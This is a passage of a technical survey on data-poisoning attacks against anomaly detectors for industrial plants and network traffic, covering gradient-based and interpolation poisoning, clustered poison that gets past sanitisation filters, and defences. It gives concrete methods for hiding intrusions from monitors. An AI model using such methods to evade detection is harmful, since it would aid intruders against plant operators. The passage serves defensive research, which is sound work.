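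### Hiding one record from an SVM

PCA lost only 0.045 here, but it failed on the Abilene network when an attacker added chaff timed to match the load. The one-class SVM lost 0.068, and it has also failed against an attacker who placed each record carefully.

Bhargava's 2019 Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates how many records an attacker must add to hide one chosen anomaly. The attacker cannot alter the anomaly. For example, a thief with a stolen credit card wants to make a particular purchase and cannot disguise it by spending less. But the attacker can create fake records with any feature values. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also knows the training data and the trained model.

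The SVM gives each record x a value

g(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

and flags it if g(x) is negative. K measures the similarity between x and the training record xᵢ, and training determines the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. For the anomaly a that the attacker wants to hide, g(a) starts out negative. The attacker makes a copy of a and moves it along the gradient of g(a)² to bring g(a) closer to zero. Computing this gradient means working out how the weights would change after retraining, which Bhargava derives from the conditions that the weights must satisfy at the optimum. The attacker then adds the finished record, and repeats the process until the SVM accepts a. This is gradient-driven poisoning.

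A heuristic version uses the setting ν, which caps the share of training records that may lie outside the boundary. With 700 records and ν at 0.02, the cap is 14. The attacker adds records that lie farther out than *a*. As these fill the 14 places, the boundary has to expand until it includes *a*. Decoys use up the labels in latent outlier exposure in much the same way.

On five datasets, mostly of network intrusions and fraud, the gradient version needed an average of 0.76% of the training data and the heuristic 1.22%. Each training set had 700 normal records, so 0.76% is about five records. With the Gaussian similarity measure that Ozbek and colleagues also use, the average was four records, and the attack always succeeded. Bhargava and Clifton's (2019) poster on the same work, *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, gives a figure of 0.01%, which would be less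 than a tenth of one record in a set of 700. The percent sign may be a mistake, and the intended figure may be the fraction 0.01, or 1%.

The false-alarm rate usually fell slightly after the attack, because a larger boundary also encloses more normal records. An operator could therefore mistake the poisoned SVM for an improvement.

Bhargava also attacked LOF, which took poison amounting to about 1.4% of the training data, and the clustering method DBSCAN, which took 6%. The SVM took the least poison to defeat, whereas in the SWaT experiment it was far more stable than LOF. Bhargava's further tests help explain the difference. When the SVM was trained with the poison made for DBSCAN, it accepted the target in at most two of ten attempts for any type of attack, although this poison made up a much larger share of the data. An SVM can therefore tolerate many records placed without regard to its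 boundary, the only kind Ozbek and colleagues tested, and still fail against four that an attacker has placed to move it.

Even if random injection had hidden one planned attack, F1 would barely have changed. The test set has about 8,190 attack records, 108 of them from the 12-minute attack on the tank. If the SVM had caught all 108 before the poisoning and none afterwards, its FNR would have risen from 0.292 to 0.305 and its F1 would have fallen by 0.009. A loss of 0.068, which looks small in the table, could therefore mean that the detector missed several such attacks completely after the poisoning.

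The percentages from the two studies don't transfer directly. Bhargava used tiny training sets and didn't require the fake records to be physically possible. An intruder who can write to the archive has the same freedom, but one who runs an optimised attack through SWaT's live sensors does not. If the share stayed at 0.76%, an intruder would need about 2,100 fake records among 276,700.

Bhargava's countermeasure takes a majority vote among ten SVMs, each trained without a random 30% of the 15 records closest to the boundary, where the poison tends to lie. This caught 60% to 90% of the hidden anomalies for each type of attack, whereas leaving out random records from the whole training set mostly caught 10% to 30%. The countermeasure also raised the false-alarm rate, in one case from 2.0% to 5.6%.

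### What a clean calibration set repairs

The SVM in the SWaT experiment used ν = 0.01, so at most 1% of its training records could lie outside the boundary. At a 10% budget, attack records make up 9.09% of the training data. At least 89% of the injected records must therefore lie inside the boundary, where the SVM's own rule would treat them as normal.

The SVM's F1 hardly fell because Ozbek and colleagues set a new threshold on their clean, labelled validation set after each contamination, instead of using that rule. The attack records presumably still scored as less normal than most genuine ones, so a stricter threshold could separate them. The small loss therefore depends on the clean validation set as well as the SVM.

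Most plants have few labelled attacks and might instead set the threshold from the training scores, for instance at a level that 1% of the training records exceed. If a detector scores every attack above every normal record, and 9.09% of its training records are attacks, the highest 1% of scores all belong to attacks. About eight in nine similar attacks would then fall below the threshold and raise no alert, despite the detector's perfect ranking. With a clean labelled set, the operator could set the threshold between the normal and attack scores and miss none.

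A protected calibration set also helps detect contamination. An operator who retrained LOF on an archive with 1% contamination would see its F1 on that set drop to around 0.4, and would be unlikely to deploy it. Anyone with a set like the one Ozbek and colleagues used would therefore easily notice the contamination that did the most damage in this experiment. The operator needs to store the set apart from the training archive, with separate write permissions. Checking each known attack separately, as well as the overall F1, would make it harder to hide a single attack.

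### Provenance and the choice of detector

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that operators need controls on the integrity of training data. A basic one is a provenance record of where each reading came from, who exported it and what processing changed it. An operator can then trace a suspicious hour of data to a particular export and remove it. Cryptographic checksums made when the historian first stores the data would expose later changes. Neither measure helps with an attack that nobody noticed, since its readings would arrive through the proper channel with intact checksums.

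The event log needs similar care. On SWaT, an engineer who cut out exactly the 12 minutes of the attack on the tank would leave almost two hours of disturbed readings in the archive. Cutting the recovery period as well removes little normal data when a plant records all day. If operators don't want an alert every time the plant settles after a fault, they can add recovery examples from events whose cause they know.

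The choice of detector depends on how much the operator trusts the archive. LOF has an F1 of 0.876 on clean data and 0.398 after 1% random injection. PCA has an F1 of 0.813 on clean data and at least 0.768 under every condition tested. PCA therefore has the higher expected F1 once the chance of such contamination exceeds about one in seven. An operator who would discover the contamination during validation can accept a higher risk and still prefer LOF.

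Techniques that limit the harm from contaminated records could shift this balance. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* compares several on four public datasets of machine faults and gradual wear, and finds that they can improve detection.

An operator can also run both kinds of detector. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds on SWaT and LOF in 36.5, so training time is no obstacle. Bhargava recommends combining unlike detectors because poison made for one mostly failed against the others. The exception was poison made for DBSCAN, which caused LOF to miss every target in seven of nine tests. Both methods look for points in sparse regions, so filling in the region around a target makes it look normal to both. A second detector of that type would therefore add little protection to LOF, whereas PCA uses different properties of the data to score a record.

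## Poisoning computed from a detector's gradients in industrial control

Bhargava's gradient attack on the one-class SVM relied on equations that hold once training has reached its optimum. Autoencoder training instead stops after some number of steps, so an attacker using gradients to poison an autoencoder has to trace the effect of each poisoning point through those steps. Researchers published gradient-driven attacks on SVMs in 2012, on neural networks in 2017 and on plant monitors in 2020.

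### Differentiating an SVM's solution

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on the ordinary SVM, which separates two labelled classes. The attacker wants the SVM to make as many errors as possible, so this is an availability attack. The attacker copies a training point from one class, gives it the other class's label, and moves it in the direction that most increases the error on a separate validation set.

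To find that direction, the attacker must know how the trained SVM changes when the poisoning point moves. Training gives every point a weight. Points safely on the correct side of the boundary get zero, points that violate the margin get the maximum, and points exactly on the margin get something in between. If the poisoning point moves only slightly and no point changes group, the in-between weights change smoothly. The conditions at the optimum then reduce to linear equations that give each weight's rate of change. Biggio and colleagues therefore take very small steps and update the SVM after each one.

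They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the same mislabelled image did before they altered it. When they attacked an SVM that separates 7s from 1s, the lower stroke of the poisoned 7 straightened until it looked like a 1. The results varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small datasets.

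### Running a neural network's training backwards

This approach does not work for neural networks, for two reasons. The equations hold only where training has fully converged, and engineers usually stop training a network before that. Solving the equations directly also requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. The image network that Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues attacked in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) has more than 450,000 weights, so the matrix would have about 200 billion entries.

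They replaced the weights that minimise the training loss with the weights that T steps of gradient descent produce. Each step is a formula, so the attacker can differentiate it. With x for the poisoning point, A for the attacker's loss and w_T for the final weights, the chain rule gives

dA/dx = (dw_T/dx) × (dA/dw_T)

The second factor is easy to compute from the trained network, but the first is difficult because x influences every training step and each step changes the starting point of the next.

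One step is short enough to work through by hand. Take an autoencoder with a single weight w, which reconstructs a reading x as wx. Training on the poisoning point reduces the loss ½(wx − x)², and one step with learning rate η gives

w₁ = w₀ + ηx²(1 − w₀)

If w₀ = 0.5, x = 1 and η = 0.1, then w₁ = 0.55. Suppose the planned attack is a reading of a = 2. The trained network reconstructs it as 1.1, so A = ½(1.1 − 2)² = 0.405. The derivatives are

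dA/dw₁ = a²(w₁ − 1) = −1.8

dw₁/dx = 2ηx(1 − w₀) = 0.1

dA/dx = 0.1 × (−1.8) = −0.18

The result is negative, so a larger x makes the network reconstruct the attack better. If the attacker raises x to 1.1, w₁ becomes 0.5605 and A falls to 0.386.

The second derivative depends on w₀, the weight before the step. With T steps, the attacker needs the weights before each step, and storing them all takes too much memory if the network is large. Back-gradient optimisation, which researchers first developed to tune the settings of learning algorithms, recovers the earlier weights by running gradient descent in reverse from w_T.

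In the example, the attacker can solve the step for w₀ and get exactly 0.5, but a real network has no such formula. Muñoz-González and colleagues' published algorithm reverses the step using the gradient at the later weight, which gives 0.505. The algorithm also uses the later weight in the second derivative, which gives −0.162 instead of −0.18. The direction is still correct, and the error shrinks as the learning rate does.

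The attacker then moves back one step. The sensitivity of A to w₀ is −1.8 × (1 − ηx²), or −1.62, which replaces −1.8 in the next calculation. The contributions from all the steps add up to the full gradient. Computing time grows only in proportion to T, and Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam filters and malware classifiers trained on 100 samples. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and 25% for a small neural network. A larger network for classifying images was much harder to damage. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones barely increased its error, while the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the data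 is poisoned.

### A monitor that retrains on its own readings

Kravchik and colleagues adapted back-gradient optimisation to industrial plant monitors that retrain only on readings that raised no alert. In their experiments, the attacker wants to hide one planned attack and can falsify only one sensor's readings.

The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of readings from a few sensors. It has 68,160 weights when it takes four signals and sequences of 20 time steps. Normal readings are scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last layer limits the output to between −1 and 1. To simulate retraining, Kravchik and colleagues start from the trained network and train it further on the poison and the last part of the original data.

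The sequences overlap, so each false reading appears in several of them and affects how the detector reconstructs the readings before and after it. The attacker therefore can't optimise one short sequence on its own. Kravchik and colleagues add operations around the network that cut a long signal into sequences and rejoin the reconstructions. This lets them compute a gradient for the whole signal, which covers at least one full cycle of the process. They call this signal a poisoning sample.

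The gradient attack starts from a normal signal and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the detector's error on the planned attack. When a step causes an alert, the attacker returns to the last accepted signal, adds it to the poisoning data and makes the next step 10% smaller. If the retrained detector starts flagging normal data, the attacker adds clean signals until the false alarms stop.

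### Stepping towards the attack without gradients

Kravchik and colleagues also tried a simpler method, interpolation, which requires the attacker to know the normal signal and the planned attack. The attacker first tries a candidate poison signal halfway along the straight line between the last accepted signal and the attack. If the detector flags it, the attacker tries a shorter step. Otherwise, the attacker adds it to the poison and takes the next step from there.

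Suppose the planned attack shifts a reading by 0.6. The attacker first tries a shift of 0.3, which the detector flags, and then 0.15, which it accepts. The attacker next tries 0.375, halfway between 0.15 and 0.6. By then the detector has retrained on the 0.15 sample and may accept a shift that it would have flagged before.

Interpolation is a heuristic attack, similar to always sending a centroid detector the highest reading it will accept. It needs no gradients, but the attacker still has to test each candidate on a retrained copy of the detector, so it requires the same white-box knowledge as the gradient-based attack.

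Interpolation is also faster, taking 28 to 47 seconds per iteration on a small rented server, compared with 53 to 84 for the gradient method. Kravchik and colleagues stopped each search after 300 iterations, so at a sequence length of 12, a search took up to 3.4 hours with interpolation and 5.8 with the gradient method.

### Synthetic signals

The first tests used noisy sine waves that rise and fall together. Each wave repeats every 500 time steps, and the planned attack raises one of them for 40 steps. The attack raises either the bottom of the wave (the low position), where the false readings stay within the normal range, or the peak (the high position), where they leave it. The table gives the largest shift that each method could hide, with the number of poisoning samples in brackets. A shift of 1 equals the full normal range.

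| Sequence length | Gradient, low | Interpolation, low | Gradient, high | Interpolation, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 (52) | 0.80 (6) | 0.30 (6) | 0.50 (10) |
| 12 | 0.90 (26) | 0.50 (106) | 0.40 (14) | 0.30 (5) |
| 22 | 0.90 (12) | 0.60 (98) | 0.40 (123) | 0.30 (2) |
| 32 | 0.90 (68) | 0.40 (89) | 0.40 (67) | 0.30 (106) |
| 42 | 0.90 (85) | None | 0.35 (45) | None |

The gradient method hid larger attacks at every length except 2. At length 12 in the low position, it reached 0.90 with 26 poison samples, whereas interpolation needed 106 to reach only 0.50. Ten samples are as long as the original training set, so 26 are 2.6 times the clean data and 106 are more than ten times. Kravchik and colleagues note that during such a long campaign, an operator might notice the attack or normal changes in the process might undo it.

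In the high position, no attack could exceed 0.50, however long the attacker kept poisoning, because the peak is already at 0.5 and the detector's output cannot rise above 1.

The table records the largest shift the attacker achieved, which the attacker may not be able to achieve reliably. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, ran the gradient method again in the low position. At a shift of 0.90 it succeeded at lengths 12 and 32 but failed at 22 and 42.

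### Recorded data from water plants

The gradient method lost its advantage on SWaT. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks from the dataset in which the intruder falsifies a tank level. The dataset contains the false levels but not the true ones, so they applied the same changes to normal recordings. They tried each attack at sequence lengths of 2, 10, 20 and 30, for a total of 28 combinations.

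Interpolation hid the attack in 25 of the 28 cases and the gradient method in 20. Where both succeeded, the gradient method needed fewer samples in eight cases, interpolation needed fewer in seven, and they tied in five. The methods therefore differed mainly in how often they failed. Half of the gradient method's eight failures came from a single attack, an abrupt false low reading that it could not hide at any of the four lengths. Interpolation hid that attack at every length, using 11 to 39 samples.

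Kravchik and colleagues attribute the change to step size. Interpolation moves as far towards the attack as the detector allows, while the gradient method takes smaller steps. They argue that small steps suit the synthetic waves, which depend on one another exactly, and that larger steps work better on real sensors, which are only loosely related. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it separately, for instance by giving the gradient method larger steps on SWaT or by loosening the link between the synthetic waves.

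Neither method was consistently better on two more water datasets added in 2022. On data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, interpolation needed one sample at length 2, while the gradient method needed 135. At length 30, only the gradient method succeeded, with 32 samples. On BATADAL, a simulated distribution network, only interpolation succeeded at length 30, with eight samples.

### Poison made for a different detector

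All of these attackers had an exact copy of the detector. Kravchik and colleagues also removed parts of this knowledge one at a time in experiments on the synthetic signals.

Kravchik and colleagues first tested what happens when the attacker wrongly guesses the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates during training. The attacker computed poison for plain gradient descent, while the real detector used Momentum or Adam, two common alternatives. In their text, they report 32 successes against gradient descent in 60 tests, of which 13 (40%) carried over to Momentum and nine (28%) to Adam. However, their detailed results list only 30 combinations and 16 successes. They apparently counted each combination twice in the text, once for each alternative optimiser. If so, 81% of the successful attacks carried over to Momentum and 56% to Adam, so a wrong guess about the optimiser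 protects the detector much less than the text suggests.

Next they gave the attacker the wrong sequence length and added all the poison at once, without checking whether it raised alerts. For a shift of 0.4, poison made for a shorter sequence worked against a longer one in 18 of 20 combinations of method and length. Poison made for a longer sequence worked against a shorter one in only 5 of 20.

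Finally they replaced the autoencoder with a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the sequence. The poison failed in all 70 tests. It reduced the convolutional network's error on the planned attack about as much as it had reduced the autoencoder's, but the remaining error was still large enough to cause an alert.

An attacker without a copy of the detector would have to train a surrogate. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested surrogates on their spam and malware classifiers, assuming the attacker knew the training data but not the learning algorithm. Poison made for one linear classifier did about as much damage to another, and somewhat less to a small neural network. Poison made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. On handwritten digits, poison made for a linear classifier had no effect on a deep network.

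In both studies, poison transferred best between similar models. In the tests on plant signals and deep networks, a surrogate with the wrong architecture helped the attacker little or not at all. None of these tests used a surrogate with both the wrong data and the wrong architecture, so they don't cover an attacker who knows neither.

### A simulated plant that reacts to the poison

Recorded data also don't show how a running plant's controllers respond to false readings. The 2022 study examined this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark. In the simulation, the planned attacks force an emergency shutdown after the falsified sensor's readings are accurate again.

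The plant's response to the poison caused two problems for the attacker. First, the detector monitors other measurements too, and it raised alerts when Kravchik and colleagues failed to predict how the poison would change them. Second, the poison disturbed the process. After poisoning, the plant shut down more often and in response to smaller attacks, so the poison could trigger a shutdown before the attacker intended one.

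Kravchik and colleagues dealt with this by training two more models for the attacker, one to predict how the monitored signals will respond to the poison and the other to predict whether the plant will shut down. Training the second model required 518 to 19,537 simulated trials for each planned attack. Even then, its F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 1, depending on the attack.

The researchers did not use the gradient method in the running simulation. It had already been erratic on recordings from the same plant, where abrupt changes in the signals made the gradients noisy. For one planned attack at length 32, it needed up to 157 samples, compared with at most 15 for interpolation. The controllers' reactions added more noise and slowed the search further.

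Interpolation succeeded in all four scenarios, with between four and 11 samples:

| Planned attack | Alerts without poison | Alerts after poison | Poisoning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

These results show that poisoning can work even when the process reacts, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an intruder could do it. Kravchik and colleagues searched extensively for attacks that would work and report one outcome for each, so the success rate over repeated attempts is unknown. Their attacker could also rehearse thousands of times on the same simulator it was targeting. An intruder with a less accurate model would make larger forecasting errors, and in this study such errors set off the detector.

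### Lower thresholds, longer sequences and a second detector

Kravchik and colleagues tested three safeguards. The simplest is to lower the detection threshold. Most of their experiments used a threshold of 0.2, so the detector tolerated errors of up to a fifth of a sensor's normal range. Two of the SWaT attacks change the tank level gradually, and at this threshold one or two poisoning samples could hide either one at any sequence length. At 0.1, one of the two became impossible to hide with either poisoning method at sequence lengths of 10 or more.

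They report that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms. Much of the attackers' success therefore came from a threshold that was looser than necessary. An operator might not be able to lower it that far on a live plant, because normal readings drift over months and SWaT covers only 11 days.

Longer sequences also increase the number of samples needed for poisoning. When Kravchik and colleagues increased the length from 2 to 30, interpolation needed 15 samples instead of one for one SWaT attack, 19 instead of two for another and 32 instead of one for a third. Detection was slightly worse with longer sequences. Averaged over five runs on all the SWaT attacks, F1 was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.

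This protection depends on the attacker having to get the poison past the detector. In the transfer tests, which skipped that check, poison made for shorter sequences usually worked on longer ones too. Longer sequences should therefore give an operator less protection if attackers can tamper with the archive.

The third safeguard is to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alert if either of them does. The attacker then has to find poison that both accept and that changes both. Kravchik and colleagues tested this with interpolation on the synthetic signals:

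| Detector | Samples to hide a shift of 0.4 | Samples to hide a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length 2 alone | 5 | 8 |
| Length 22 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

For the larger shift, the attacker needs 62 samples, more than six times the original training data, but the attack still succeeds. Kravchik and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the pair of detectors, which would raise a false alarm whenever either detector did.

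The 70 failures against the convolutional network suggest that an operator might gain more by combining different architectures, which fits Bhargava's advice to combine unlike detectors. But the attacker in those tests prepared poison only for the autoencoder. An attacker who knew about both networks could test each candidate on copies of both, as the attacker did with the pair of autoencoders.

### Poisoning every training step

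Kravchik and colleagues' attacker acts only between retrainings. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied a stronger attacker who sees a network's current weights at every training step and can add new poison to each batch. The attacker's goal was to make an image classifier useless.

They built on research into distributed learning, in which many computers each calculate a gradient and send it to a central learner. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers, for instance one that pushes the average gradient in the opposite direction to the honest one. Someone who can only contribute data has less freedom, because the learner computes the gradient from the data itself. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore start with a harmful gradient g and look for a set of data points S that would produce something close to it:

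choose S to maximise Sim(g, average gradient of S)

Sim measures how similar the two gradients are. The calculation is a form of gradient inversion, which privacy researchers use to reconstruct private training data from a gradient. In their case a solution exists because real data produced the gradient, but here there may be no set of valid images whose gradient matches g exactly, so the attacker has to settle for the closest match.

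The approximation was good enough to reduce neural networks to random guessing, in some cases with only 1% of the data poisoned. Some attacks also succeeded against a learner with a defence designed to stop malicious gradients. Overall, poisoned data did less harm than sending harmful gradients directly.

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues barely affected a deep network with a similar share of poisoned data. Their attacker prepared the poisoned points in advance, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker adjusts them to the current weights at every step. The networks and data also differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is a reason not to treat the earlier result as evidence that deep networks are inherently robust.

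An intruder who falsifies plant sensors does not have this access. The operator collects the readings before training on them, and the intruder cannot replace them between training steps. The attack would be more relevant to a detector that updates its weights continuously from live data, if the intruder could also read those weights.

### Whether real attackers would compute gradients

One objection to this research is that real intruders do not compute gradients. The attacker in these experiments needs the detector's architecture and training data, enough computing time to retrain it hundreds of times, and, for a reacting plant, an accurate simulator. An intruder with enough access to obtain all this may have easier ways to avoid an alert.

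Biggio and colleagues call it generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, and Muñoz-González and colleagues say that full knowledge may not always reflect practical cases. Both groups defend the assumption as a way to analyse the worst case. If a detector withstands an attacker who knows everything, the operator does not have to guess how much a real attacker knows. Both add that an attacker can use surrogate data or a surrogate model in place of missing knowledge.

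Biggio and colleagues raise two further doubts about their own attack. First, their attacker chooses the label of each poisoning point, but in practice a trusted person may assign it. This matters less for anomaly detectors, which treat every training record as normal. Second, the attacker may be unable to produce real data with the ideal feature values they calculated. In the chemical plant, for example, the attacker could set one signal directly but could only predict how the others would respond.

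Kravchik and colleagues' results support the objection taken literally. On SWaT, interpolation hid more attacks than the gradient method did, and in the running simulation it was the only method the researchers could use. The threat is no less serious, though, because an attacker can still poison the detector without gradients. The attacker does need a good copy of the detector, as the 70 failures against an unfamiliar architecture indicate.

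A gradient search used as a worst-case test can miss poison that a simpler method finds, so its failure does not prove that a detector is safe. On the SWaT monitor, the gradient search failed to hide the abrupt false low reading, but interpolation hid it at every sequence length tested.

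## Filtering training data, and attacks built to pass the filter

Kravchik and colleagues' attackers had to poison the data without triggering the plant monitor, because the operator retrained only on readings that had raised no alert. An operator can also remove suspicious records from an archive before training any model on it, a process called sanitisation. Unlike the training methods that tolerate contamination, sanitisation leaves the model and its objective unchanged. But the tool that picks out suspicious records is usually an anomaly detector too, so an attacker may be able to deceive it in the same ways.

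### Letting time slices vote

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, cleaned training data for detectors that inspect the contents of network packets. They observed that a particular attack usually fills only a short part of a long recording. A worm outbreak, for instance, fades once defenders patch or isolate the infected machines. They therefore cut the recording into slices of about three hours, trained a small detector on each, and had every detector check every packet. Detectors trained on a slice containing the attack will probably accept it, and the others should flag it.

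The score of a packet is the weighted share of detectors that flag it:

score = Σ nᵢLᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here Lᵢ is 1 if detector i flags the packet and 0 if it doesn't, and nᵢ is the number of packets in slice i. In a simpler version, all votes count equally. The defender removes every packet that scores above a voting threshold V and trains the final detector on the rest.

Suppose 100 detectors vote equally and V is 0.35. If an attack appears in 10 slices, the other 90 detectors flag it, and the defender removes it. If it appears in 70 slices, only 30 detectors flag it, and it stays. The vote works as long as

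1 − V > Nₚ

where Nₚ is the share of detectors that have learned to accept the attack. A lower V withstands more poisoned slices, but it also removes more legitimate packets of unusual kinds, because fewer objections are enough.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts. The first 300 hours supplied 100 voting detectors, the next 100 hours were the data to clean, and the last 100 hours were for testing. The recordings contained real attacks on forum software. They cleaned the data for two detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both learn short byte sequences:

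| Detector and host | Attacks caught, before → after cleaning | False-alarm rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Anagram had missed every attack because the same attacks were in its training data. When trained on the cleaned data, it caught them all, but its false-alarm rate of 0.10% on www1 still meant about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 99 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server to check whether they do any harm. They also chose the value of V that gave the best detection, which an operator with no labelled attacks could not do, so the 100%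 detection rate is a best case.

### An attack in every slice

A long-running attack defeats the vote. Cretu and colleagues inserted the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, with V at 0.35. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. It presumably still caught the test data's other attacks, which the vote had removed from training. False alarms did not increase, so they gave the operator no warning.

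By the formula above, with equal votes and V at 0.35, the attacker needs to reach only 65 of the 100 slices. The attack has to last a long time, but it may need very little traffic. If a small detector can learn to accept a packet from a single example, the attacker only has to send one every few hours for about 12 days. This contamination attack requires no gradients and no knowledge of the detector.

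The attack works only if the packet looks the same each time. Cretu and colleagues also tested attack code that rewrites itself with every copy, putting 20 variants into each slice and another 100 into the data to be cleaned. Every voting detector flagged all 100, because it had learned only the variants in its own slice.

Their remedy for the long-running attack is for each site to build a second model from the packets that its vote removed and share it with the other sites. A site then drops any training packet that matches another site's model of rejected traffic. In tests with one poisoned host and two unpoisoned ones, this raised detection from about 45–52% to 100%. A quick version, which deletes the byte sequences that the two models have in common, took less than half a minute but roughly doubled false alarms at best. Rechecking the packets took 11 to 33 minutes and avoided this increase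 in false alarms.

Sharing fails if the attacker poisons all the sites at once. A hostile partner could also share a model of legitimate traffic and have that traffic removed at other sites. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not address it. The method also seems better suited to web servers, which often receive the same exploits, than to industrial plants, whose sensor readings depend on their own equipment.

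### Filters that score each record

Many other filters ignore time. The defender fits a scoring rule to all the data, poison included, removes the highest-scoring records and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined five such filters for data with two labelled classes, such as spam and legitimate email:

| Filter | Score of a record | Similar detector |
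|---|---|---|
| Class average | Distance to the average of all records with the same label | Centroid detector |
| Slab | The same, but measured only along the line between the two class averages | None |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | KNN |
| Training loss | Error of a model trained on the unfiltered data | Autoencoder |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | Size of the part that lies outside the data's main directions | PCA |

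The SVD filter works like the PCA detector on the Abilene network, except that it doesn't subtract the mean first. Its main directions are therefore those that account for most of the data points' total squared length.

Four of the five filters thus resemble detectors that attackers have already poisoned. Fitting such a filter to an untrusted archive means training an anomaly detector on contaminated data, which is the problem the filter is meant to solve.

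### Poison that ignores the filter

A defender can avoid this circularity by fitting the filter to records known to be clean. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) fitted a separate outlier detector to trusted records from each class. They set each detector's threshold so that, for example, 99% of the trusted records would pass, and removed any new record that scored above it.

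They tested the filter on gradient-driven poison for linear classifiers. The attack tries to cause as many errors as possible and only has to keep feature values within their permitted range, so the poison can lie far from real data. In a two-dimensional illustration with 50 clean points, a single poisoning point moved steadily away from its class and stopped only at the edge of the permitted square.

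The table shows results for one of their filters, which measures the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted records. The number of poisoning points is 20% of the number of clean training records.

| Data and attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, no poison | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Spam, gradient-driven poison | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spam, random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |
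| Digits 1 and 7, no poison | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7, gradient-driven poison | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter removed most of the damage from the gradient-driven poison and barely reduced performance on clean data. It was less effective against random label flips, where the attacker gives real records the wrong label, because these records are less extreme and so harder to detect. The gradient-driven poison did more harm than label flips to the spam classifier without a filter, but less with one. Similarly, on Abilene, the most effective attack on ordinary PCA had the least effect on Antidote.

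Paudice and colleagues argue that checking a small part of the data by hand is often feasible even when checking all of it is not. Their experiments don't test whether checking a small part is enough, because the trusted set was as large as the clean training set, with 200 emails or 800 digits in each. A defender with that many trusted records could have trained the classifier on them.

### Poison clustered to look normal

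Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The poison had to work against whichever of the five filters the defender used. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to at most 3% of the size of the clean set, and the defender then removed the 5% of records in each class that scored highest on the filter.

The attacker gets past three of the filters by placing the poison in tight clusters. The nearest-neighbour filter has the same weakness as KNN on SWaT. Each of six identical records has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so all six pass the filter however far they are from the rest of the data.

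Clustering also works against the SVD filter, which Koh and colleagues set to leave out at most 5% of the data's total squared length. Suppose 1,000 clean records have an average squared length of 1, and the attacker adds 30 copies of a record of length 2 that is perpendicular to every clean record. The copies account for 120 of the new total of 1,120, or 10.7%. This is over the 5% limit, so the filter includes their direction among the main ones, and their score drops to zero.

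The training-loss filter fails for a similar reason. Fitting one strange record reduces a model's total loss only slightly, but if the data contains 30 copies of that record, fitting it reduces the loss on every copy. The copies then have a low loss and pass the filter.

A defender might respond by deleting duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. No two records are then identical, but the poison is still clustered.

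### The filter as a constraint

Clusters do not fool the class-average filter. If 1,000 clean records have an average of 0 and the attacker adds 30 copies of a record at 10, the average moves only to 0.29, and the copies are still 9.71 away from it. The slab filter is just as stable, because it also depends on averages. The attacker therefore has to keep the poison within the limits of these two filters, which become an extra condition in the bilevel problem:

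choose P to maximise L_test(w*)

with every point in P passing the filters fitted to D ∪ P

Here w* is again the result of training on D ∪ P, and L_test is the classifier's loss on the test data. The gradient version takes a step that increases this loss, then moves each poison point to the nearest position that both filters accept. The poison slightly shifts the filters' limits, so the attacker can recalculate them after each step. With only 3% poison, however, the averages hardly move, and calculating the limits once from clean data works almost as well.

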